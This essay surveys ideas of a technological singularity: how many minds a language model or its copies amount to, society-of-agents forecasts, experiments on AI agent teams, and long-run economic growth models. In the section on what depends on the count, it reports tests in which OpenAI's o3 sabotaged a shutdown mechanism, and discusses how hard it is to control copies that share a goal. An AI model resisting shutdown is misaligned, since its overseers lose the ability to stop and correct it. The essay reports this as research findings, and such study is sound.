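Chatbots make counting minds a practical problem. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates for the mind in a large language model, if it has one. Suppose people hold a million conversations with one model, and in a thousand of them it drifts once from its usual helpful character into the same second character. The number of minds involved would differ greatly depending on which candidate is counted.

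| What counts as one mind | Number of minds |
|---|---|
| The trained model | 1 |
| Each piece of hardware that runs it | As many as there are pieces of hardware |
| The model in each conversation | 1,000,000 |
| Each stretch of a conversation in one character | 1,001,000 |
| Each character, wherever the model adopts it | 2 |

Hardware is a poor candidate for the mind we talk to when we use a language model, because a single chip can process many conversations at once, and one conversation can move between data centers in New York, Texas and California from one reply to the next. The trained model is also a poor candidate, because it behaves so differently in different conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers concludes that we talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory of one conversation. He calls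 them "quasi-agents" and leaves open whether they have real beliefs.

Beckmann and Butlin mostly agree with Chalmers, but they disagree about what happens when a company switches to a different model in mid-conversation. Chalmers thinks the same conversation partner continues, while they think a new mind takes over. Their reason is that a model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and draws on stored internal signals from the earlier tokens to write each new one. In Llama 3 70B, a model at least twenty times smaller than the leading systems, token 101 draws on 64,000 such signals of 128 numbers each, or about eight million numbers.

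Those signals can carry plans that are not yet in the text. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", internal activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model began the line and influenced the words that followed. Another model that took over halfway through the line would receive the words without the signals, and might end the line with "habit" instead.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks there is no lasting conversation partner, because only the transcript and the model's weights connect the steps of the computation. Beckmann and Butlin propose that the stored signals are the missing connection. But when a conversation moves to another server that runs the same model, operators usually don't transfer these signals, and the model rebuilds nearly identical ones from the transcript. So the transcript and weights are the only connections between servers,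 although they preserve much more than Birch supposed.

Some evidence also supports counting minds by character. In long conversations, some users lead a model into a character that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers named Aura. Beckmann and Butlin took such a conversation with the model Qwen 3 32B and shifted the stored signals for its own earlier words by about 15% towards the ordinary assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always replied that it was a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always replied that it was a language model. This was a small, preliminary experiment on one model. Beckmann and Butlin also concede that treating Aura as a new mind has an odd consequence, since it would begin its existence with access to another mind's memories.

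A familiar character is a poor guide to the number of minds. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares recognizing Claude's manner to recognizing a guitarist's style. Listeners can hear that a new solo is typical of David Gilmour even if an imitator is playing it. Similarly, several systems can share one character, and a system can remain the same system when its character changes.

### Six cases

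The table applies the four tests to machines, groups and one unusual kind of human brain. "One running model" means one model in one conversation.

| Case | Shared goals | Shared memory | Single point of decision | Dense communication | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running model | Yes, while its character holds | Yes | Yes | Yes | One |
| 10,000 copies that never communicate | Alike, but each may want its own task done | Only from training | No | No | 10,000 of one type |
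| Coordinated team of agents | Usually, by assignment | Shared files, private working memory | Often a lead agent | Partly | One agent at best, several minds |
| Firm of people and AI | In part | Records, but not private knowledge | Yes, for official acts | No | One agent, many minds |
| Market | No | Little beyond prices | No | No | Many |
| Brain with separated hemispheres | Mostly | Older memories, some new ones | Usually | Within each half, little between them | One or two |

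A single running model is the clearest case of one mind, even though reasoning models can simulate debates among several voices. Copies that don't communicate are the clearest case of many minds, even though they have the same skills and values and tend to give similar answers to the same question. They might even act in concert, as the cultures do in Bostrom's case of convergence. But they can't divide up work as they go. If 10,000 copies each search one of 10,000 places at random, they will cover only about 6,300 places on average. Copies that could talk to one another would cover all 10,000, and each could use what the others found.

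A coordinated team does have this advantage, but its members usually exchange finished messages, not the millions of numbers behind each word. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household assistant in 2030 that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve an internet connection and brings in models from other companies. They would count the agents by looking for groups with a coherent set of goals, whichever company built the parts. This is hard from outside because two programs may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

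A firm can pass the test of decision but fail the test of communication, which makes it an agent on List's account but hardly one mind. A market passes neither test. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes society as a "super-organism" that regulates itself, adapts, and is shaped mostly by interactions among its members. A market fits this description well, but it has no goal of its own. When the price of wheat rises, the rise results from the actions of thousands of buyers and sellers, not from a decision by the market.

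Even in people, it can be unclear how many minds there are. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The patients generally behave as one person in daily life. But when researchers show an object to the right half alone, a patient may say there was nothing to see and yet pick out the object with the left hand. Philosophers have never agreed on whether such a patient has one mind or two. If the answer is uncertain for a brain we can examine, there may be no exact answer for a swarm of programs either.

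### What depends on the number

Goals and decisions allow fairly sharp distinctions, because there is a yes-or-no answer to whether the copies would accept one another's success in place of their own, and to whether the lead agent's decisions bind the others. Memory and communication, however, are matters of degree. Engineers could gradually increase communication between two agents, from occasional messages to a constant exchange of internal signals, without any single step turning two minds into one.

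Many forecasts don't depend on whether we count copies of a model as one mind or many. Ten thousand copies will do the same research either way, and their output depends on how well they coordinate. But the count matters for control. Ending a conversation shuts down an agent if every conversation is a separate agent, but it has little effect on copies that all share one goal, because the rest can carry on. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when their instructions said that the computer held the only copy of them. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the models may have reacted to the dramatic wording instead.

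Liability raises the same problem, since a penalty deters only if it reaches the agent that did the harm. Arbel and colleagues propose to draw the boundary by law. AI agents would run companies owned by identifiable humans, and each company would hold the money and computing power its agents need. The agents in charge would have good reason to share control only with agents that share their goals, and companies that chose badly would run out of resources. Over time, each surviving company should behave like one agent with stable aims. Nobody has tried this, and it assumes that AI managers can recognise which other AIs share their goals, which humans can't yet do reliably.

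When machines are closely linked but not fused, the choice between the single-mind and society readings depends on how many minds they count as. Suppose 10,000 copies of an AI in one data centre work under a lead agent, write to a common memory and together outperform every human institution. Supporters of either reading could claim that event as their singularity. If the same copies worked for rival firms and kept their results secret, they would be a society, however similar they were.

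## A society of humans and machines

A society can be far more capable than any of its members even if none of them is superhuman. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, predict that the next great leap in intelligence will take this form. All three work with Google's Paradigms of Intelligence research team. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They consider the idea of a single self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong".

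They cite two sources for that idea, and neither fits well. They cite Vinge's 1993 paper for the word "singularity" and Kurzweil's 2005 book for "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". But only one of Vinge's four routes is plainly a single machine, and another, a network that wakes up together with its users, is close to what the three propose themselves. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology. Bostrom's scenario, in which a leading project's AI takes control, would have been a better target.

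### The argument from earlier leaps

The case that Evans and colleagues make is mostly historical:

1. Human intelligence is already collective. It depends on relations among people with different perspectives and can't be measured on one scale.
2. Earlier leaps in intelligence created new social units that could think together, not better individual brains.
3. AI continues this series, because language models learn from the accumulated record of human communication.
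4. So the next leap will also be social, and most of the members of the new society will be machines.

For the second premise, they point to language, which let knowledge build up over generations, and to writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy, so they conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

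Writing and law support the premise well, since scribes had no better brains than their illiterate ancestors. But the series begins with primates, whose intelligence grew with the size of their social groups, according to Evans and colleagues. This claim rests on the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's finding that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If social life favoured bigger brains, the first leap in the series did improve the individual.

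A historical pattern also need not continue after its cause is gone. Nobody in Sumer could enlarge a scribe's brain, copy it or speed it up, so the only way to get more intelligence was to connect more people. Engineers can do all three to an AI model. The later leaps may therefore show only what happens when the members of a society can't be improved.

The third premise could also support the opposite conclusion. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people combines in one system a wider range of knowledge than any person has had, so it might be the first individual to absorb much of what a society knows. A defender could answer that a society also produces new knowledge, through experiments and disagreements that no archive contains. But that answer is about how intelligence works now, and the historical series does not support it.

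### A debate inside one model

Evans and colleagues also rely on an experiment on reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied whether this writing resembles a conversation. Evans and Agüera y Arcas worked on both papers.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models, including one closely related to each reasoning model. Another AI model counted how often the texts contained questions with answers, changes of perspective, conflicts between views and reconciliations of those views. After adjusting for length, the share of texts containing questions with answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for its related chat model, and the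 share containing changes of perspective was 21 points higher. For QwQ-32B, the gaps were 46 and 38 points.

The researchers tested whether conversation improves reasoning in a much smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They separated its internal activity into thousands of recurring patterns and chose one that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened this pattern while the model attempted 1,024 puzzles from Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. For example, a player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The unaltered model solved 27.1% of the puzzles. Strengthening the pattern raised this to 54.8%, and weakening it reduced it to 23.8%.

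Doubling the accuracy is a large effect, but conversation may not have caused it. Weakening the surprise pattern reduced all four conversational behaviours, yet lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Strengthening a random conversational pattern raised accuracy only about 4 points more than strengthening a random pattern unrelated to conversation. Strengthening the surprise pattern also led the model to check its results nearly six more times per puzzle. A model that writes "Oh!" may do better because it then looks for mistakes, although the researchers estimated statistically that checking and similar strategies account for less than a quarter of the gain.

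Their training experiments are better evidence. When they rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, its reasoning began to include self-questioning and contrasts between different views. They also trained versions of the model on worked solutions before the rewards began. After 40 steps of training, the version trained on dialogues solved about 38% of the puzzles, compared with 28% for the version trained on monologues about the same problems. With a second small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. But a version of the first model without this earlier training eventually caught up, so for that model the dialogues mainly made learning faster.

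Evans and colleagues overstate their evidence when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of the large reasoning models. Their interventions used small models and mostly one arithmetic game, and their evidence about the large models is a statistical association.

Even if dialogue improves reasoning, this dialogue took place inside one running model, which is the clearest case of a single mind by the tests for counting minds. The AI judge found as many as seven personalities in a single text. It had also estimated the number of speakers in transcripts of human debates quite accurately, but this only shows that it can tell voices apart. One mind can produce several distinct voices, as a novelist does when writing a convincing quarrel among seven characters.

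Kim, Lai and colleagues decline to say whether the texts come from a simulated group or from one mind that imagines a group. Evans and colleagues accept that reasoning can be social "even when it occurs within a single mind". If so, a single mind could have some of the benefits of a society without belonging to one. The experiment is evidence that good reasoning includes disagreement, but not that a superhuman system would have many members.

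### A global brain, AI services and a patchwork

Other versions of the society reading don't depend on what happens inside a model. In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, the systems theorist Heylighen expected the web to become a "global brain" for humanity. His main mechanism is stigmergy, in which agents unintentionally help one another by changing their shared environment. Ants do this when they leave scent trails, and people do it when their clicks help a search engine rank pages for the next user. People also develop new ideas together when they build on what strangers have put online. Better communication speeds up invention, which in turn improves communication. Heylighen extrapolated this growth to a singularity around 2040.

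He later argued against Chalmers in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He claimed that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a network of people, computers and other technologies, because intelligence needs rich interaction with the outside world. That conclusion does not follow, because a single machine could interact with the world through a robotic body, as Chalmers replied to similar objections.

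In the slides for a talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way for AI to become superintelligent without a superintelligent agent. He observed that AI systems perform tasks, and that the research and development that produces them is also a collection of tasks, so AI can automate it too. Better AI then speeds up the development of AI, until there is a service for nearly every task, including developing new services. The system of services as a whole would then have general intelligence, but no single service would need to have it.

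In the full report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) contrasts this process with an agent that improves itself. In his model, the system can supply agents as one kind of product, but progress doesn't depend on them. He also denies that a group of highly intelligent agents must behave as one agent with one goal. People would guide and monitor the process without having to take part in every step. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen with many specialised tools and no single mind in charge.

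*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers a network that nobody designed as a whole. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do any task humans routinely do, and suggests that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which can do all these tasks alone. To write a financial report, for example, a lead agent might send one agent to find company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations, and then combine the results. Standard protocols that let agents find and instruct one another would make it easier for them to work together in this way.

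Their economic argument is that most tasks don't justify the price of the most powerful model, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that directs each task to the right one. The network might become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better lead agent. Either way, it might be unclear when this happens, because testing each agent separately would not reveal what they can do together.

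| Version | Members | What connects them | What emerges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and agent society | People and a larger number of AI agents | Institutions and changing teams | A leap in joint intelligence |
| Global brain | People, computers and other technologies | The web as a shared environment | Superhuman intelligence in the network |
| AI services | Specialised systems under human guidance | Automated research and development | Superintelligent services for nearly every task |
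| Patchwork AGI | Limited AI agents, perhaps with some people | Lead agents, markets and protocols | Ability at least as general as a human's |

On the society reading, a patchwork AGI would be a large step toward a singularity, because it would show that a network can have a general ability that none of its parts has. It would not by itself be a singularity, since matching the range of tasks that humans can do is much less than far exceeding every member of the society.

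### What happened to Drexler's forecast

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post, argues that the report neglected foundation models, large models that learn from broad data and can then do many tasks. A few companies trained general models that their customers adapted to particular jobs, whereas readers of the report could easily imagine developers training a separate model for each task in the economy. In his review, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler said that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated, but that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well.

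Drexler was more successful in predicting how AI would improve AI. The systems that Ord lists automate parts of research, much as Drexler described, and none of them is an agent that repeatedly rewrites its own mind. But his argument that general agents would offer no compelling value over a set of services looks weaker now. Evans and colleagues point to OpenClaw, an open-source platform for multi-purpose agents that stay active on a computer, and people evidently find such agents useful.

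It is harder to say whether Drexler was right about the number of minds. In the discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* on the forum LessWrong, the post's defender said Drexler had correctly predicted millions of AIs. A critic replied that everyone had expected AI to be copied, and that there were only a handful of AIs in the sense that mattered, because the copies of GPT-4 had the same memories and nearly the same values. The defender answered that GPT-4 was still a bounded service and did not plan with its other copies. Both descriptions were accurate in 2023. The copies did not act as one agent, as Drexler had predicted, but AI systems were less varied than he expected.

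One general model can also replace some teams of specialists. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) describes how to turn a team into a single agent that keeps the division of labour as a library of skills and selects each one when needed. Such an agent can perform about as well as the team and respond faster, while processing much less text. It selects skills less accurately once the library grows beyond a certain size, mainly because it confuses similar skills, but sorting them into a hierarchy helps.

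### When a team beats one agent

The society reading depends on groups being much more capable than their members, and researchers can test this with small teams of AI agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of task, model and team design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Teams and single agents had the same tools and instructions and about the same total computation.

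There were four designs. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Centralised teams had a lead agent, decentralised teams debated as equals, and hybrid teams combined a lead agent with some direct discussion. The table gives relative changes, so an 80.8% gain in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Tasks | Success of one agent | Best team design | Worst team design |
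|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents, but results varied widely. In financial analysis, agents could study news, official filings and business operations at the same time, and a lead agent could combine their findings. In the game Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Their discussion used computation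 that the task needed.

The cost of coordination also grows faster than the team. A single agent took about 7 turns of reasoning per task, while a centralised team took 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate the number of turns T for a team of n agents as

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

which gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, each agent has too little computation left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

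Teams were also less likely to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this holds generally, better models will reduce the need for teams on any given task. But the limit isn't strict, since debating teams did better than single agents on office work, where single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. The estimate also becomes much less certain when the analysis accounts for many of the results coming from the same six sets of tasks. And better models let people attempt harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail more often than not.

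### Copies, diversity and institutions

Human groups often solve problems better when their members know different things and are willing to disagree. Copies of one model, like the copies of Ava, are likely to share blind spots. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tracks the accuracy of teams of agents running on one model. On reasoning tasks such as abstract algebra, accuracy falls sharply once a team exceeds its best size, but it holds up better in larger teams on tasks that depend more on knowledge. Teams of the smallest models never reliably beat a single agent. These results are consistent with shared blind spots, but the difficulty of coordinating agents could also explain them.

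Kim, Gu and colleagues tested this more directly by trying 13 mixed teams of models on web research. Mixed teams with a lead agent succeeded 12.6 percentage points less often than teams using only the strong model. Mixed teams of equals did 2 points better, mostly because of their strongest member. Mixing models therefore doesn't always add useful diversity, especially when some are weaker. Tomašev and colleagues even see an advantage in copies, because agents that share a base model are less likely to work at cross purposes. If Kim, Lai and colleagues are right about the variety of voices in one model's reasoning, copies could also take different approaches when asked, but they would still lack any knowledge missing from their shared training.

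Supporters of the society reading can reply that these experiments tested groups too small to be called societies. No team in the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues had more than nine agents, and the researchers consider it an open question whether much larger groups would specialise usefully or spend their effort on communication. Holding total computation equal is the right way to test whether organisation alone adds ability, but real societies usually grow by adding members who bring their own brains. Similarly, a company with more computers could run more agents without giving each one less computation. It could instead give all the extra computation to one agent, but a long chain of reasoning takes time, while many agents can work at once.

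Institutions might also reduce the drawbacks. Evans and colleagues note that a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. They want similar roles for AI agents, including government systems that audit the AI used by companies. The team experiments give this some support. On one measure of the extra work that mistakes cause as they spread, where a single agent scores 1, teams whose agents worked independently scored 17.2 and teams with a lead agent to check results scored 4.4. Final failure rates differed much less, so better organisation helped but did not prevent most failures.

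Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest that agents might share their internal signals directly, because turning every thought into text is slow and loses information. This could make large groups much more effective. It would also make them more like single minds by the test of dense communication, so the most effective group of machines might be close to a single mind.

People would be harder to absorb in this way, but none of these team experiments included people. Tomašev and colleagues observe that human help could make general ability trivial to achieve, because people can supply whatever the machines lack. They would still count a network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the machines set the goals and hired people only for narrow tasks.

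Human participation also creates a problem for reading the singularity as a society, because human civilisation could already do far more than any one person long before there were computers. Evans and colleagues count language and writing among the earlier intelligence explosions. The arrival of a society of people and machines would therefore be a singularity only if that society surpassed what human society could already do without AI.

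## Accelerating change that nobody directs

Human society grew more capable for thousands of years before anyone built a computer, and its progress seems to have accelerated for much of that time. If the singularity is a distributed process, then it is a period of acceleration like this one, and nobody has to direct the feedback loop behind it.

Veitas and Weinbaum illustrate the loop with farming. People who knew a little about growing food could settle in one place. Their settlements brought new problems, such as how to store grain and divide up work, and what people learned by solving them allowed the settlements to grow further. Nobody involved was trying to accelerate change. Veitas and Weinbaum trace the loop back about 2.5 million years, to the first toolmakers, and regard the singularity as one long transition.

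People may still direct parts of the process. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) observes that chipmakers adopted Moore's law as a road map and spent vast sums to keep up with it. But they did not decide what everyone else would do with the chips.

### The growth equation

A short equation describes how strong the feedback has to be. If A is the level of technology and t is time in years, then

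dA/dt = c × A^(1+b)

The left side is how fast technology improves. The constant c sets the initial pace, and b measures the feedback. When b is zero, technology improves by the same percentage every year, which is exponential growth. When b is above zero, the percentage rises as technology improves, and when b is below zero, it falls.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and c is 0.02, so technology improves by 2% a year at first, whatever the value of b.

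| Feedback | A after 25 years | A after 45 years | A after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | 2 | 10 | No finite value |
| b = 0 | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| b = −0.5 | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.25 |

With b at 1, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the one after that 6.25. Infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years, so A has a finite-time singularity. In general, if A starts at A₀ and b is above zero, A diverges at

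t = 1/(c × b × A₀^b)

Weak feedback delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it. With b at 0.1, A diverges after 500 years. Tadepalli's equation for AI research also takes this form when AI labour grows as A^η, with b equal to λη − β.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that forecasts of explosive growth are fragile. In the models it criticises, machines replace human labour, and a slight change in one exponent determines whether growth settles down or goes to infinity. A slight change in b has a similar effect. If b is 0.05, A diverges in year 1,000, and if b is −0.05, A has grown about a millionfold by then and its growth rate has halved. Yet after 50 years the two values of A are 2.79 and 2.65, a difference that would be hard to detect in real data, so measuring b requires a much longer record.

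### Why no real quantity becomes infinite

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, uses a small example to show how growth can accelerate without becoming infinite. He imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and education doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples every input and raises output to 36. Another round raises it to 1,764. If technology had stayed the same, output would only have doubled each generation.

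The economy's output remains finite after any number of rounds. The smooth equation gives infinity because it treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to make and adopt, as Ord also found for self-improving machines. Growth may also run out of resources. When Roodman included depletable natural resources in his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

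The economist Robert Solow once joked about the difference between saying that a quantity will eventually exceed any bound, as an exponential does, and saying that it will do so "before Christmas". A model that makes the second kind of claim must break down before the date it predicts. Roodman quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret a singularity in such a model as a sign that the system will change its behaviour. It could then grow more slowly, collapse, or do something the equation doesn't describe.

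### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is the best-known version of the process reading. According to the law, each stage of technology provides the tools for the next, so progress is exponential. A single technology improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off, but by then engineers are working on its replacement. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in this way, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Kurzweil adds that the rate of exponential growth itself rises, because successful technologies attract more money and people.

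A common criticism is that an exponential curve has no special point. If computing power doubles every two years, a graph of the twenty years from 2000 has the same shape as a graph of the twenty years from 2020, once the vertical scale is adjusted. Both seem to turn sharply upwards near the right-hand edge, but the bend moves when the graph covers a different period. People at any point on the curve can see slower change behind them and faster change ahead.

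An exponential curve has no point that marks the singularity, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold on other grounds to get a date. Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his threshold of machine intelligence a billion times greater than all human intelligence today. If machine intelligence doubled every year, a threshold of a million times would make the date about ten years earlier.

Nordmann disputes that technological change is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer arrive, and in those years child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann was born in 1956, and in 2008 he thought he had seen less progress, most of it in information technology. A reader of his article replied by listing dozens of changes since 1957, from satellite navigation to brain scans.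 Both lists depend on what each writer chose to include, but Nordmann is right that faster chips do not show that technology in general is accelerating.

The process reading therefore needs a quantity to represent technology as a whole. Researchers have mostly used world population and the value of everything the world produces, because they can estimate both at least roughly going back thousands of years.

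### Population and the date of doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who worked on cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), and two of his students calculated in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), they reasoned that most animals compete for food, so crowding slows their population growth. Humans can communicate and form coalitions to solve problems, so a larger human population might grow faster.

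Von Foerster and the students collected 24 estimates of world population over nearly two thousand years and fitted the growth equation to them, with population in place of technology. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best-fitting feedback exponent was about 1, as in the fastest case in the table. With that exponent, world population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. This gives 5.4 billion for 1994, slightly below the true number, and 18 billion for 2017, more than twice the true number. November 13, 2026 has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive according to the Slovenian news report *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

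The paper caused a worldwide sensation, as MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*. But Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, calls the paper tongue-in-cheek and says that von Foerster expected some form of control to limit the population.

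In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer explained population growth over the past million years mainly by advances in technology. Only one family can farm a given field, but any number of families can use the same idea about farming. A larger population has more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports a larger population. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* notes that this model fits the population estimates well until a couple of centuries ago, when people above a certain income stopped responding to economic progress by having more children. Kremer adjusted his model to account for this.

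Population became a poor measure of what people could do once they were getting richer as well as more numerous. Hanson and Roodman therefore used gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so the early figures mainly reflect population estimates. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE, for example, is four million people times $400 each, or $1.6 billion at 1990 prices.

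### One curve or a series of jumps?

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled the economy as growing at a steady rate for a very long time and then switching to a much faster one. He argued that growth had not accelerated continuously. The table gives his preferred estimates.

| Way of life | Time for the economy to double | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
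| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 2020 |

The industrial figures look odd because, in the model, industrialisation is a gradual transition that was still under way in 2000, when the economy was doubling about every 15 years. Hanson suggests that a faster way to grow may be possible only once the economy has reached a certain size or level of technology. It then starts in a small part of the economy and becomes visible in the total only once that part has grown large.

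Hanson's model missed the historical figures by 1.7% on average. The best single curve of von Foerster's type missed them by 10% and became infinite in 2004. However, Hanson's model has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong.

Growth became more than a hundred times faster at each switch. If another switch were similar, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, though in the abstract of a later version Hanson gives the doubling time in days. This speed forecast rests on three earlier switches, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human economy. The forecast of the date is weaker still. Depending on what Hanson assumed about the length of each era, the next switch was due in 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. He also tested the model on data up to 1900, and it predicted 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, when the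 true figure was 37-fold.

Roodman tried to explain the whole history with one accelerating curve. He added random shocks, because plagues and wars have large, lasting effects, and used data on world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019 to estimate the strength of the feedback. In most simulated futures, output becomes infinite within decades. The middle estimate for when this happens is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Without the shocks, a curve that becomes infinite in 2047 puts world product at $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion in 2046. These figures imply a b of about 0.56, which is weaker feedback than von Foerster's but easily strong enough to make output infinite.

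Roodman then tested the model by predicting each period from earlier data only. World product in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories, and in 1870 and 1913 it was higher than in over 90%. All four values since 1990 were unusually low compared with the simulations. A single curve with random shocks describes the broad trend well, but it tends to underestimate growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimate recent growth.

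### How good are the ancient figures?

Both models depend on estimates for times when hardly anyone counted people or goods. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed, such as radiocarbon dates, which roughly indicate a region's population. He found very little support for a long accelerating trend before the Industrial Revolution. A single jump in growth around that time fit the evidence at least as well.

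In the discussion below Garfinkel's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that the figures from 1 to 1500 CE are probably too unreliable to use. A 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 could remove the apparent acceleration over that period. But he thinks dropping these figures doesn't strengthen the case for separate jumps, because that case relies on the same poor data and on the traditional belief that farming and industry were sudden revolutions. He also argues that the better records since 1500 show continuous acceleration and don't fit a series of steady growth rates well. However, Garfinkel's single jump could have taken several centuries, so those records don't settle the question.

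The date of the supposed singularity also depends on which period of past growth one extrapolates from. In AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, the trend from about 0 to 500 CE reaches infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 in the late twentieth century. Hanson's model requires steady growth among hunters and early farmers, but he admits in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on those eras are pretty poor.

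The long record is thus good evidence that growth is much faster now than in the distant past, but poor evidence about how it changed in between. A precise forecast such as 2047 is subject to all the uncertainty about that path, and Roodman's 16-year range covers only the uncertainty within his own model.

### Growth stops accelerating

The acceleration has also stopped, at least for now. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled*, plots how long the world economy took to double at different times. For most of history the doubling time falls in a nearly straight line, on course to reach zero in the early twenty-first century, but it stops falling around 1960.

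Roodman notes that population growth peaked at about the same time, at 2.1% a year in 1968, and has since fallen by half. Yet SciTechDaily reports that von Foerster's equation stayed accurate until about 1993. The equation could still match the number of people after the growth rate peaked because the actual rate in 1968 was higher than the 1.7% the equation gave. The equation's rate then rose to about 3% by 1994 while the actual rate fell, but it took decades for the population it predicted to clearly exceed the actual one.

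Alexander's explanation is that one link in the feedback loop broke. For most of history, a richer society fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the twentieth century, families had fewer children than they could afford. Wealth went into machines instead, and as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". Societies could still send more people to university, but they could no longer turn money into ever more researchers.

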